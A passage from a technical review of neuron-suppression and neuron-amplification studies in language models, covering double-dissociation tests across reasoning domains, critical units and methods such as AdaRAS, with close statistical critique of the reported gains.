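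A neuron with a high positive score is "good" for the task, and one with a strongly negative score is "bad". Since the gradients are computed as the neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value, the score already estimates how zeroing the neuron would affect the questions used to select it. Whether the effect carries over to new questions still needs testing. Li and colleagues selected the neurons on five examples per task and tested them on 100 others, each in three versions.

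One of their four tasks is CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. They report relative changes, from which the approximate accuracies follow:

| Model | Intact | 100 "bad" neurons zeroed | 100 "good" neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 56% | 61% | 37% |
| Llama 2-13B | 66% | 71% | 49% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 67% | 74% | 29% |

Suppression raised accuracy in all three models, by five to seven points. The three versions of a question are not independent, so it is safer to count whole questions. Li and colleagues count a question as understood if the model gets at least two of its three versions right. By that count, Llama 2-7B had a net gain of 11 questions out of 100, Baichuan 2-7B seven and Llama 2-13B four. A net gain of four can't be statistically significant in a paired test. The other two gains could be, depending on how many questions each model lost.

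The "good" neurons had a larger effect. Zeroing 100 of them, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in the seven-billion-parameter models, lowered Baichuan 2-7B's accuracy to within a few points of the 25% expected from guessing. This nearly shows that the subset is necessary for this task in this model. Zeroing 100 random neurons did not reduce accuracy in any of the three models. Still, the questions require everyday knowledge and the model has to answer with a letter, so the neurons might contribute more to recalling facts or choosing among the options than to inference.

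The gains from zeroing "bad" neurons also varied across tasks and models. In Llama 2-7B, accuracy rose by 24% in relative terms on judging the sentiment of film reviews, but fell on chunking (dividing sentences into phrases). In Llama 2-13B, the gain on sentiment was under 1%. Whether a neuron is "bad" also depends on the task. When Li and colleagues amplified the good neurons and suppressed the bad ones for commonsense questions, performance on sentiment could get worse, and doing the same for sentiment could worsen performance on commonsense questions.

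## Whether suppression harms reasoning alone

Suppressing a set of neurons may lower accuracy on logic problems because the neurons serve logic, or because the model has become worse at everything. Researchers separate these possibilities with a test from the study of brain injuries, the double dissociation. Suppressing set A must harm task A and spare task B, while suppressing set B must harm task B and spare task A. Invented results for logic and grammar could look like this:

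| | Logic accuracy | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 95% |
| Set A suppressed | 60% | 93% |
| Set B suppressed | 92% | 65% |

The result for set A would be weak evidence by itself, because slight general damage harms tasks with many steps the most. The result for set B makes general damage an unlikely explanation, because if reasoning were simply more fragile, both interventions should have harmed it more than other tasks.

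Even after a double dissociation, the two tasks may both need some neurons that are in neither suppressed set. The result also applies only to the tasks that researchers compare. For example, neurons that serve logic, arithmetic and code but not grammar would seem specific to logic if researchers compared logic only with grammar.

### 46 tasks in six large models

Han and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind on feed-forward neurons. Of their 46 tasks, eight test language (such as choosing "is" or "are"), 20 test formal reasoning, nine test physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and nine test social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). They chose these four domains because neuroscientists link each to a different network in the human brain. They used six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

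For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores and changed their activations while the model worked on a different task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They call the method ablation, but it replaces the neurons' activations with those from the altered version of the problem the model was solving.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains. Neurons from another domain are a stricter control than random neurons because they are about as numerous as the selected ones and also strongly influence answers, though on other tasks.

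| Domain | Its neurons, its own tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

All figures are losses in accuracy points. Suppressing neurons from the other domains lowers accuracy on formal problems by only 1.9 points (last column), so these problems are not simply sensitive to any suppression.

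These averages imply a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. Suppressing language neurons lowered accuracy on the 38 tasks in other domains by an average of 0.46 points. Since 20 of those tasks are formal, formal tasks lost at most 0.46 × 38 / 20, or about 0.9 points, on average, unless accuracy rose on the physical and social tasks. By the same calculation, suppressing formal neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by at most about 0.7 points. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, and neither of its comparisons is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15).

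The overall figure of 25.9 points is high largely because formal reasoning has many tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points. Same-domain losses still exceeded cross-domain losses in every model, ranging from 18.2 to 26.4 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.8.

Han and colleagues also give an example of the damage in generated text. They zeroed the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B, then asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the language neurons zeroed, the model still described the physics correctly but made errors such as "entangment". When the physical-reasoning neurons were zeroed instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions about the band. The example covers only one question,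 and they give none for formal reasoning.

### Logic within formal reasoning

The formal domain consists of nine arithmetic tasks, seven code tasks and four logic tasks. Two of the logic tasks use syllogisms and two use propositional rules such as "if smart, then bold", with one task of each kind in English and the other in symbols. Han and colleagues report no separate losses for logic, and the average for formal reasoning is a very poor measure of them because only 12 of the 380 formal pairs have a logic task on both sides. Raising the average loss on those 12 pairs from zero to 100 points would raise the formal average by only 3.2 points.

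Another 128 pairs combine logic with arithmetic or code. Their results could show whether suppressing neurons for syllogisms also harms addition, and vice versa, which is the comparison needed to distinguish logic from related skills. But the published average combines these pairs with 240 that involve no logic.

Separate figures would still be hard to interpret, because in three of the four logic tasks the altered problem differs from the original only in that the model must identify the wrong conclusion. Swapping the activations of neurons that respond to the word "wrong" could therefore reverse the answer without affecting the inference. Two of the physical tasks also use opposite questions, such as which object is easier or harder to stack. Some of the small cross-domain losses may therefore come from changing neurons that distinguish between opposite questions.

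Similar wording could also make tasks in the same domain look related. Four of the arithmetic tasks are spelled-out versions of four others, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. Grouping with the best text measure matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78.

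They then used a regression to estimate how strongly belonging to the same domain predicted shared neurons after controlling for prompt similarity. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the text measures. With SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors according to their meaning, it was only 0.14, though still statistically significant. Shared meaning may therefore explain a good part of the overlap between tasks.

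### Selective but not necessary

The size of the loss depends heavily on the inserted values. Han and colleagues compared three kinds in Qwen2.5-32B:

| New values | Formal neurons, other formal tasks | Formal neurons, other domains | Language neurons, other language tasks | Language neurons, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the altered problem | 32.9 | 2.7 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 8.0 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
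| Zero | 6.2 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 0.7 |

Setting formal neurons to any of these values lowers accuracy roughly nine to 13 times as much within their domain as outside it, so the selectivity is not a side effect of one method. But when the new values carry no information about the problem, accuracy on formal tasks falls by only six to eight points. The six models average about 85% on these tasks, so they remain well above chance. These neurons therefore contribute selectively to formal reasoning but are not necessary for it. Most of the 32.9-point loss comes from giving the model evidence for the wrong answer.

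Larger subsets do more damage but are less selective. Han and colleagues varied the size of the subset in the same model, using values from the altered problem and averaging over the four domains. Increasing the subset from 0.1% to 5% of the neurons raised the same-domain loss from 18 to 43 points and the cross-domain loss from 2 to 17. A subset large enough to reduce formal reasoning to chance might therefore also harm many other abilities.

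### Three models out of ten

AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success in smaller models. In ten instruction-tuned models with at most 13 billion parameters, they suppressed the top 1% of residual-stream units from their contrast between hard and easy sums. They then tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark. As a control, they suppressed three random sets of the same number of units.

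The human brain network identified by this contrast responds more strongly as a task gets harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore expected that suppressing the corresponding units would reduce a model's accuracy more on harder questions. Llama-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-1.1-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini showed this pattern. In the other seven models, suppressing the selected units did not have a significantly different effect from suppressing random ones.

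This test could miss units that serve mathematical reasoning. If a small model already scores close to the 25% expected from guessing on the hardest questions, its accuracy there can't fall much further. Suppressing the units might then reduce accuracy most on easier questions, contrary to the prediction.

The three positive results don't show a double dissociation either, because AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the arithmetic units only on this benchmark. They did not test them on grammar or social reasoning, so the suppression may have caused general damage. They also did not test logic.

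The same procedure worked much better for language. Units that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of invented words proved important in all ten models tested for language. Suppressing these units lowered scores on three language benchmarks, even when they made up just 0.125% of all units. With 1% suppressed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" after an equal number of random units were suppressed.

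AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that a model without its language units can't do any task presented as text, because it can no longer process the question. Han and colleagues found that suppressing language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The results may differ because the two studies selected for different things. Contrasting sentences with invented words can pick out units that the model needs to process any text. Han and colleagues instead contrasted "the keys" with "the key" just before the verb, which picks out neurons that help determine whether the verb is "are" or "is". A model hardly needs those neurons for a syllogism whose answer is "yes" or "no".

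### A few units that every task needs

Qin and colleagues found four critical units in Llama-3.2-3B that caused an extreme rise in perplexity when zeroed. To select units without using any task, they fed a model a 30-token Wikipedia passage, added random noise to the input vectors 100 times, and ranked all units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the units one after another, from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on the passage was at least ten times its original value.

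Qin and colleagues suppressed between three and 45 units in each of 21 models. The three models that scored zero on all seven benchmarks have 70 or 72 billion parameters, yet only seven units were suppressed in one of them and three in each of the other two. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, following instructions, code, two kinds of mathematics and factual questions, but none tests logic by itself.

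When asked for the sum of 2 and 2, the two Llama-based models responded with a row of slashes. Two of the zero scores don't measure correctness. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Qin and colleagues counted whether a response contained anything that looked like code. On MGSM, a set of word problems, they counted whether it showed signs of mathematical working, such as operators or the word "therefore". A model that scores zero on both can no longer produce organised text.

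The critical units thus behave like a neuron that scales every signal in the model. They are necessary for mathematics and presumably for logic, just as they are for naming the capital of France. Qin and colleagues also conclude that the units control basic language processing rather than particular tasks.

The collapse also has a sharp threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing any three of the four critical units raised perplexity from 13.5 to at most 30, and only suppressing all four caused the collapse. In other suppression experiments, a subset selected for reasoning might happen to include a whole critical set, and the model would then fail the reasoning test because of a general collapse in its language ability. A random control would rarely reveal this, because a random draw is very unlikely to contain the same few units. Measuring perplexity or reading some of the output would.

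### A logic module built by training

Researchers can train a model to contain a module instead of searching for one in an ordinary model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started with pretrained models of 135 million to three billion parameters and made four copies of every layer. Each copy, called an expert, is meant for one of four areas: language, logic, social reasoning or world knowledge. At each layer, a small network called the router sends each token to one of the four experts.

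MiCRo's training had three stages. The experts first learned from 3,055 examples, mostly step-by-step solutions in which GPT-4o had assigned every sentence to an expert. The router then learned where to send each token from the same examples. Finally, the whole model trained on 939,000 general instruction examples, and the experts largely kept their specialisations.

Removing the logic expert from the two Llama versions of MiCRo sharply lowered accuracy on MATH and GSM8K, whereas removing the social expert raised it slightly. Removing the language expert caused large losses on every benchmark. Because MATH and GSM8K both test mathematics, these results do not establish that the logic expert serves logical reasoning more broadly. On BBH, a collection of hard tasks that includes logical-deduction puzzles, the experts' contributions overlapped.

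These removals differ from suppression in an ordinary model because the designers decided in advance that there would be four experts and trained the router to send mathematical text to one of them. A large drop in performance after removing that expert confirms that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that a model trained only to predict text would develop the same divisions. Removing an expert is also a much larger intervention, because each expert is a complete copy of every layer, including attention, whereas suppression targets a fraction of a per cent of the feed-forward neurons.

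MiCRo shows that the separation is possible without a loss in performance, since it matched or exceeded models with the same four-part layout whose experts had no assigned roles. But those models reasoned comparably well, so reasoning does not require dividing the work by subject.

MiCRo also provides a check on the contrast between hard and easy sums. When the researchers applied this contrast to the Llama versions of MiCRo, the top 10% of units were disproportionately in the logic expert, so the contrast can find a mathematics module where one exists. The seven negative results in ordinary models are therefore less likely to be due to a useless contrast, although a module that training has so clearly separated is probably much easier to find than one that emerged by itself.

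### Why the results differ

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that model size may explain their mixed results. The largest of their ten models has 13 billion parameters, while the smallest that Han and colleagues used has 24 billion. But size predicts little within either study. Phi-3.5-Mini showed the specialised pattern although it is one of the smaller models in its group. Among the six larger models, the same-domain loss was 23.5 points at 24 billion parameters, 18.2 at 70 billion and 23.1 at 123 billion.

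A model's competence at a task may matter more than its size. Han and colleagues kept a task for a model only if the model solved at least 60% of the task's problem pairs in both versions, so that the model had an ability that suppression could damage. The MATH questions were not filtered this way.

The way each study selected neurons explains more of the difference between their results. Han and colleagues' attribution score excludes neurons the model needs for every task, such as those that keep its output fluent, as long as their activations don't change between the two versions of a problem. The remaining neurons help to distinguish one answer from another, so it is not surprising that they differ between addition and emotion. Qin and colleagues selected units for their effect on ordinary text, which favours the units that all tasks share. A model can contain both kinds, so the collapse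 on seven benchmarks doesn't refute the double dissociation.

The contrast between hard and easy sums lies in between. It selects units that respond differently to the two sets of sums, whether or not they influence the answer, so it can pick out units that merely register large numbers. Suppressing those units should do about as much damage as suppressing random ones, as happened in seven of the ten models.

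The type of unit supports the same conclusion. Suppressing a coordinate of the residual stream removes part of what every earlier layer has added, so it is more likely to mix the effects of several functions than suppressing a feed-forward neuron. Since 1% of the residual-stream units in Llama-3-8B and 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model both come to 1,311, the number of units does not explain the difference. Qin and colleagues found a similar contrast within single models, where a few outputs of W_down were enough to cause a collapse but the ten top-ranked units in the hidden layer were not.

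The larger study also has the advantage of testing a broader range of tasks. When Han and colleagues select neurons using sums of two numbers and test them on sums of three, the two tasks are closely related. AlKhamissi and colleagues select units using sums and test them on geometry, probability and algebra, where a problem may take many steps and the model can fail at any of them. A selective effect is harder to demonstrate on such a benchmark, but it would be better evidence about reasoning in general.

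*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* groups a model's modules into networks according to the skills they support. It reports distinct clusters, but not the highly localised specialisation of some biological brains. This is compatible with the finding that suppressing neurons that favour one domain by a factor of ten lowers performance in that domain by only six to eight points.

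Size, selection rule, unit type and tasks all differ between the main studies, so their results can't show how much each factor contributes. Researchers could separate the factors' effects by applying both selection rules to the feed-forward neurons and residual-stream units of the same models, using the same test problems.

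## Amplifying neurons to raise accuracy

If some neurons support correct reasoning, amplifying them might help a model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Published gains are mostly a few percentage points of accuracy, far smaller than the largest losses from suppressing neurons, and nearly all come from mathematics and coding benchmarks. Even a reliable gain would show only that the neurons can influence the answer, not that they are sufficient for reasoning.

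### Factors, offsets and timing

Researchers either multiply a neuron's activation by a factor above one or add an offset to it. Multiplying changes strongly active neurons most and leaves a neuron at zero unchanged, while adding an offset shifts every value by the same amount.

Constant offsets have a simple effect on the feed-forward block. With offsets δ_1, δ_2 and so on for the selected neurons, the block's output becomes

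FFN(x) + δ_1 v_1 + δ_2 v_2 + …

The offsets added to the neurons of one layer do not depend on the input x, so together they have the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream.

Most researchers amplify throughout the answer, but the strength can also vary from token to token. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, looked for neurons that are more active in long, self-correcting solutions than in short ones. The top-ranked neuron jumped after the word "wait" and then faded, so they made the factor do the same. In Qwen2.5-7B, the factor t tokens after "wait" is

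1 + α × (0.17 − 0.033 × log(t − 0.997))

With their setting of α = 4 and natural logarithms, the factor is about 2.4 at the first token, 1.7 at the second, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.07 at the hundredth.

### Multiplying activations by 1.1

Tang and colleagues multiplied the activations of their selected neurons by 1.1 in five models and tested the models on the MATH benchmark. For comparison, they amplified equal numbers of neurons chosen in four other ways: at random, by highest average activation, by Wanda and by MathNeuro. Wanda comes from research on shrinking models and here scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the size of its weights. Their version of MathNeuro selects neurons that are active in correct solutions but not in incorrect ones.

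| Model | Intact | Selected neurons | Random | Most active | Wanda | MathNeuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.74% | 31.28% | 28.57% | 27.78% | 28.05% | 28.93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.71% | 50.11% | 47.35% | 47.34% | 47.36% | 47.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.20% | 50.13% | 47.43% | 47.83% | 47.86% | 48.61% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.59% | 17.03% | 14.61% | 13.65% | 14.00% | 15.51% |
| Qwen mathematics model | 75.05% | 76.91% | 75.00% | 74.87% | 74.20% | 75.58% |

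Amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy by 1.9 to 2.5 points, while every other choice of neurons left it within one point of the intact model. The gain therefore depends on which neurons are amplified. Accuracy rose in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and subject. The exception was number theory in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell from 42.69% to 42.32%.

The average gain over the five models is 2.2 accuracy points. The paper describes it as a 2.4% relative improvement, but 2.4 is the gain in points for Llama-3.2-3B, where the relative gain is 5%.

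The strength of the evidence depends on how many problems the models attempted. Tang and colleagues list 5,000 test problems, so 2.4 points would be a net gain of 120. That gain would be significant under McNemar's paired test unless more than about 3,700 answers had switched between right and wrong. But some scores don't fit the listed numbers. Number theory has 540 problems, for example, so a score of 42.69% would mean 230.5 correct answers. Mistral's scores in that subject include 7.41%, 9.26%, 11.11% and 12.96%, which are 4, 5, 6 and 7 problems out of 54. If all the test sets were a tenth of their listed size, 2.4 points would be only 12 problems, and the gain would be significant only if amplification made nine or fewer correct answers wrong.

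After amplification, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B also have the same scores in geometry (40.59%) and intermediate algebra (28.27%). This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy first rose and then fell as the amplification factor increased from 1.05 to 1.25. It also rose and then fell as the selection threshold increased, which left fewer neurons to amplify. These smooth changes suggest that the effect is real. However, the paper lists a single set of problems for both development and testing, so part of the reported gain may come from choosing the setting that happened to score best on those problems.

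Tang and colleagues also tested two benchmarks outside mathematics. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 66.08% to 69.57%, compared with 65.79% for random neurons. On CommonsenseQA, it rose from 68.30% to 70.27%. But another table gives 67.15% and 68.85% for the amplified model on the same two benchmarks, which would reduce the gains to 1.1 and 0.6 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both benchmarks also depend on facts that the questions leave out, so even the larger gains wouldn't show better deduction from stated premises.

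### MathNeuro in its original form

The MathNeuro column above is not a fair test of the method that *Math Neurosurgery* introduced. The original method scores individual weights, in attention as well as in feed-forward blocks:

score = size of the weight × size of the activations it multiplies

It then keeps the weights that rank highly on mathematics problems but not on reading or general-knowledge questions. The version above instead compares correct with incorrect solutions.

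MathNeuro also multiplies weights rather than activations. Multiplying a neuron's whole output vector v by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying its activation a by 1.1, since a × 1.1v equals 1.1a × v. But MathNeuro selects individual weights, so it may strengthen only some entries of the vector.

The original method raised scores on GSM8K word problems by 4% to 17%, depending on the model, with scaling factors of up to 1.1. Scores on reading and general knowledge barely changed. The selection was stable, as two random samples of at least 100 problems gave sets of weights that overlapped by about 95%.

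The accuracy gains are less certain than the selection. The experimenters used 200 test problems, tried eight cut-offs between 0.01% and 15% of the weights, and reported the one that worked best. Strengthening random weights also raised accuracy in some models.

### An offset with a gate

Dong and colleagues use offsets in their method, AdaRAS. For AIME, they set aside 15 problems and sampled four pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for each. They then selected 50 neurons by the difference in mean activation, using the sign filter. While the model generates an answer, they change each selected neuron at every step:

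a_i' = a_i + α S_i

Here S_i is the neuron's mean activation on correct solutions minus its mean on incorrect ones. With α = 1, the offset would move the neuron from its mean on incorrect solutions to its mean on correct ones. In the main experiments α was between 0.1 and 0.3, so a neuron with a mean of 0.2 on correct solutions and −0.1 on incorrect ones would receive an offset of at most 0.09. For neurons that are more active in incorrect solutions, S_i is negative and the offset lowers their activation.

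An early version corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore added a gate, so that AdaRAS changes the neurons only when the small classifier predicts from activations on the prompt that the model will fail. They trained the classifier for AIME on 828 examples labelled by whether the unmodified model had solved them. The gate adds about a tenth of a second per problem.

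Most of their tests used Qwen3-1.7B or the larger Qwen3-4B, with the offsets applied to neurons selected using AIME. The table converts their percentages into numbers of solved problems. It omits HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which use stricter tests for the same coding problems as HumanEval and MBPP.

| Benchmark | Problems | 1.7B intact | 1.7B with AdaRAS | 4B intact | 4B with AdaRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
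| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 71 | 79 | 103 | 115 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 | 450 | 456 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 | 1,223 | 1,239 |
| HumanEval (code) | 149 | 115 | 118 | 136 | 138 |
| MBPP (code) | 378 | 260 | 273 | 300 | 311 |

### Three more problems

The paper's abstract highlights gains of over 13% on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 47.83% to 60.87% on AIME 2024 and from 40.91% to 54.55% on AIME 2025. The test sets contain only 23 and 22 problems, according to the appendix, so each gain is three problems. Even if the model still solved every problem it had solved before, a paired test on either set gives p = 0.25. For the two sets combined, the net gain of six problems is significant only if the model lost none.

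A small change to the prompt can affect accuracy as much as amplifying neurons. Removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" lowered the unmodified model's score on the 2024 problems from 11 to 7 and raised its score on the 2025 problems from 9 to 11. With the phrase removed, AdaRAS raised the 2024 score to 10 and left the 2025 score at 11.

The decoding method also affects accuracy. These tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Dong and colleagues also ran a reasoning-tuned version of Qwen3-4B four times with the random sampling settings that its developers recommend. AdaRAS raised average accuracy from 60.87% to 61.96% on AIME 2024 and from 75.00% to 76.14% on AIME 2025. Each gain amounts to one extra correct answer over the four runs, out of 92 and 88 answers respectively. Switching the unmodified model from greedy decoding to sampling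 raised accuracy more, from 56.52% to 60.87% on AIME 2024 and from 63.64% to 75.00% on AIME 2025. AdaRAS's gain with greedy decoding may therefore come partly from compensating for a method that suits this model badly.

The larger test sets give better support. Over all eight sets, Qwen3-1.7B had a net gain of 52 problems out of 2,632, or 2.0 points, and Qwen3-4B had a net gain of 54. A net gain of 52 is significant unless roughly 700 answers changed, more than a quarter of the total. The most convincing result on a single benchmark is Qwen3-4B's net gain of 12 problems on AIME-Extend, which is significant if the model lost no more than nine problems that it solved before amplification.

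Every set in the table also improved. Eight improvements out of eight in one model would be unlikely if the intervention had no effect. However, Dong and colleagues searched for the best strength and don't report which problems they used for the search. Suppose they had tried three strengths on the test problems and kept the best for each set. If the strengths had no effect and gave independent results, the probability that at least one would improve a given set would be 7/8, and the probability that all eight sets would improve would be (7/8)^8, or about 34%. Neighbouring strengths usually give similar results, so the actual probability would be lower.

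The transfer results are harder to attribute to a lucky selection of neurons. With offsets added to neurons selected from AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 52 more problems than the unmodified model across MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC-12, HumanEval and MBPP. With neurons selected separately for each benchmark, it solved 38 more than the unmodified model. AdaRAS therefore probably raises accuracy slightly on mathematics and code, though by much less than the headline AIME figures suggest.

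### Random neurons and the gate

Amplifying random neurons lowered the number of AIME problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved from 11 to eight on one test set and from nine to six on another. Dong and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate changes are harmful. But these losses are as small as the main gains the paper reports, and it gives only one result per test set, without showing how much the results vary with the choice of random neurons.

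They also removed one component of AdaRAS at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024, of 23 | AIME 2025, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 11 | 9 |
| Full AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |
| Without the gate | 13 | 10 |
| Without the sign filter | 12 | 10 |
| Neurons ranked by probe weights | 10 | 11 |

No version differs from full AdaRAS by more than four problems on either set, so the table can't show which component matters most.

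The gate makes random controls especially important, because it can make even a disturbance unrelated to reasoning raise accuracy. For example, suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and the disturbance changes a fifth of its right answers to wrong and a fifth of its wrong answers to right. Without a gate, 10 answers change each way and accuracy stays at 50%. With a gate that applies the disturbance to 80% of the problems the model would fail and 20% of those it would solve, eight answers are corrected and two are spoiled, so accuracy rises to 56%.

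To separate the two effects, researchers would need to apply the same gate to random neurons. The paper doesn't say whether its random test used the gate. Dong and colleagues did add the gate to a rival method that selects neurons by probe weights. This raised the total number of solved problems across the eight sets by only nine and lowered the number on three sets, which supports their view that the gate isn't the main source of the gains. Still, the gated rival method solved 28 more problems than the unmodified model, compared with 52 more for AdaRAS, so the choice of neurons may matter less than the AIME results suggest.

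Accuracy also depends on the strength α. On AIME 2024 it peaked at 0.3 and fell back to the unmodified level at 0.7, while on AIME 2025 it peaked at 0.4. Accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B similarly rose and then fell as the factor increased, but one AIME problem is worth more than four points, so the exact peaks mean little. A decline at high strength is plausible because *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) reports that overly strong steering severely damages the language of models that write long chains of thought.

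### Better inference, longer answers or better formatting

A model can score higher because it makes fewer mistakes, because it writes more and corrects some of its mistakes, or because more of its answers are complete and in the right format. Longer reasoning is a plausible explanation, since *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* also shows that steering activations in certain layers can control how long a model reasons.

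AdaRAS slightly shortened the average answer on five of the six benchmarks that Dong and colleagues checked, by 8% on AMC-12 and by less than 5% on the other four. On HumanEval, the average answer grew by 11%. Longer answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains in mathematics.

More self-correction also does not guarantee higher accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues separately measured the effects of amplifying neurons and of inserting the word "wait" after sentences with several digits. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. In the table, "reflection" is the share of answers with phrases such as "wait" or "let me double check".

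| Intervention | Accuracy | Average length in the paper | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 328 | 10.2% |
| Inserted "wait" | 66.0% | 377 | 47.8% |
| Constant factor | 69.2% | 329 | 11.4% |
| Both | 66.4% | 385 | 45.4% |
| Inserted "wait" and decaying factor | 72.0% | 369 | 49.4% |

Inserting "wait" made answers longer and far more reflective, but accuracy fell. A constant factor alone changed almost nothing. Across three models and three benchmarks, it raised accuracy in two of nine cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five. The largest fall was from 65% to 45%, for the Qwen2.5 mathematics model on a set of 40 competition problems. Amplification therefore doesn't automatically help, even with neurons that are more active in good solutions.

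Because these neurons were selected by comparing long, correct and reflective solutions with short, incorrect and unreflective ones, they may respond mainly to length or style. The decaying factor did better than the constant one, raising accuracy in eight of the nine cases and leaving it unchanged in the other. On MATH-500, it raised the mathematics model's accuracy from 68% to 76%. The difference between the two factors suggests that the timing of amplification matters, although they may also have differed in strength.

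Formatting is harder to rule out. For the mathematics problems, Dong and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, and an automatic marker may count a correct answer as wrong if the box is missing. Neither they nor Tang and colleagues report how many answers were missing or cut off. If amplification only helped the model finish more often, accuracy would rise without better inference. The shorter answers on AMC-12 fit this explanation, but they also fit more direct reasoning. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the largest group of amplified neurons is in the final layer, where changes affect the wording of the answer most directly.

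Dong and colleagues present three AIME problems in which the steered model avoided a mathematical error. In one, the unmodified model evaluated a product of logarithms as 1/3, while the steered model correctly obtained 3. These changes go beyond formatting, but almost any successful second attempt will contain a correct step where the first had a mistake, so the examples don't show that AdaRAS made such errors rarer. Marking every step in a large random sample of answers, with and without amplification, would test more directly whether it did.

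### Tests on logical deduction

No published study seems to have measured accuracy on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter or FOLIO while amplifying only feed-forward neurons. In the closest experiment, reported in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) used GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 345 million parameters. The model had to continue logic prompts, such as one stating that all philosophers are thinkers and that Socrates is a philosopher. They selected neurons that were more active on such prompts than on neutral text and multiplied those neurons' outputs by factors from 1.1 to 2.4.

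Akhtar and colleagues measured the probability of the correct next token, not accuracy. At the best layer for logic, this probability rose by a relative 6.8% on average. A probability of 0.20, for example, would become about 0.21, which would seldom change the model's answer. They acknowledge that a higher probability could also come from recognising a familiar pattern.

They attribute the small gain to the model's high initial confidence, since tasks with lower initial probabilities improved more. But their measure, relative gain, exaggerates this relationship, because a probability of 0.5 can at most double while a probability of 0.01 can rise a hundredfold.

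Amplification experiments on deduction benchmarks have targeted parts of the model other than neurons. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) strengthened attention heads while the model processed the prompt. Each prompt labels its premises "Rule1", "Rule2" and so on, and the intervention strengthens the link between each label and the text of its rule.

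| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-2 32B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 600 | 79.7% → 82.5% | 65.0% → 67.5% | 76.3% → 76.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 99.2% → 99.4% | 92.6% → 93.0% | 99.4% → 99.0% |
| Logical deduction | 300 | 88.0% → 89.7% | 51.3% → 54.3% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| FOLIO | 204 | 69.6% → 71.1% | 64.2% → 64.2% | 70.6% → 72.1% |

Accuracy rose by at most three points, and the largest gain in problems solved was 17, for Qwen3-32B on ProofWriter. Nguyen and colleagues selected between 7% and 20% of the heads, but applying the change to every head also raised accuracy in the two 32-billion-parameter models. The improvement may therefore depend less on which heads they strengthened than on the information they added. Their intervention gives the model correct information about which text belongs to which rule, while multiplying a neuron's activation does not.

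In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) instead added a fixed vector to the residual stream at the middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Among other tasks, they tested the model on the deduction task from bAbI, a set of simple question-answering exercises. In a typical item, the model is told that mice are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a mouse, and must name what Gertrude fears. The vector improved accuracy on this task and on GSM8K, and a vector derived from either task also helped with the other.

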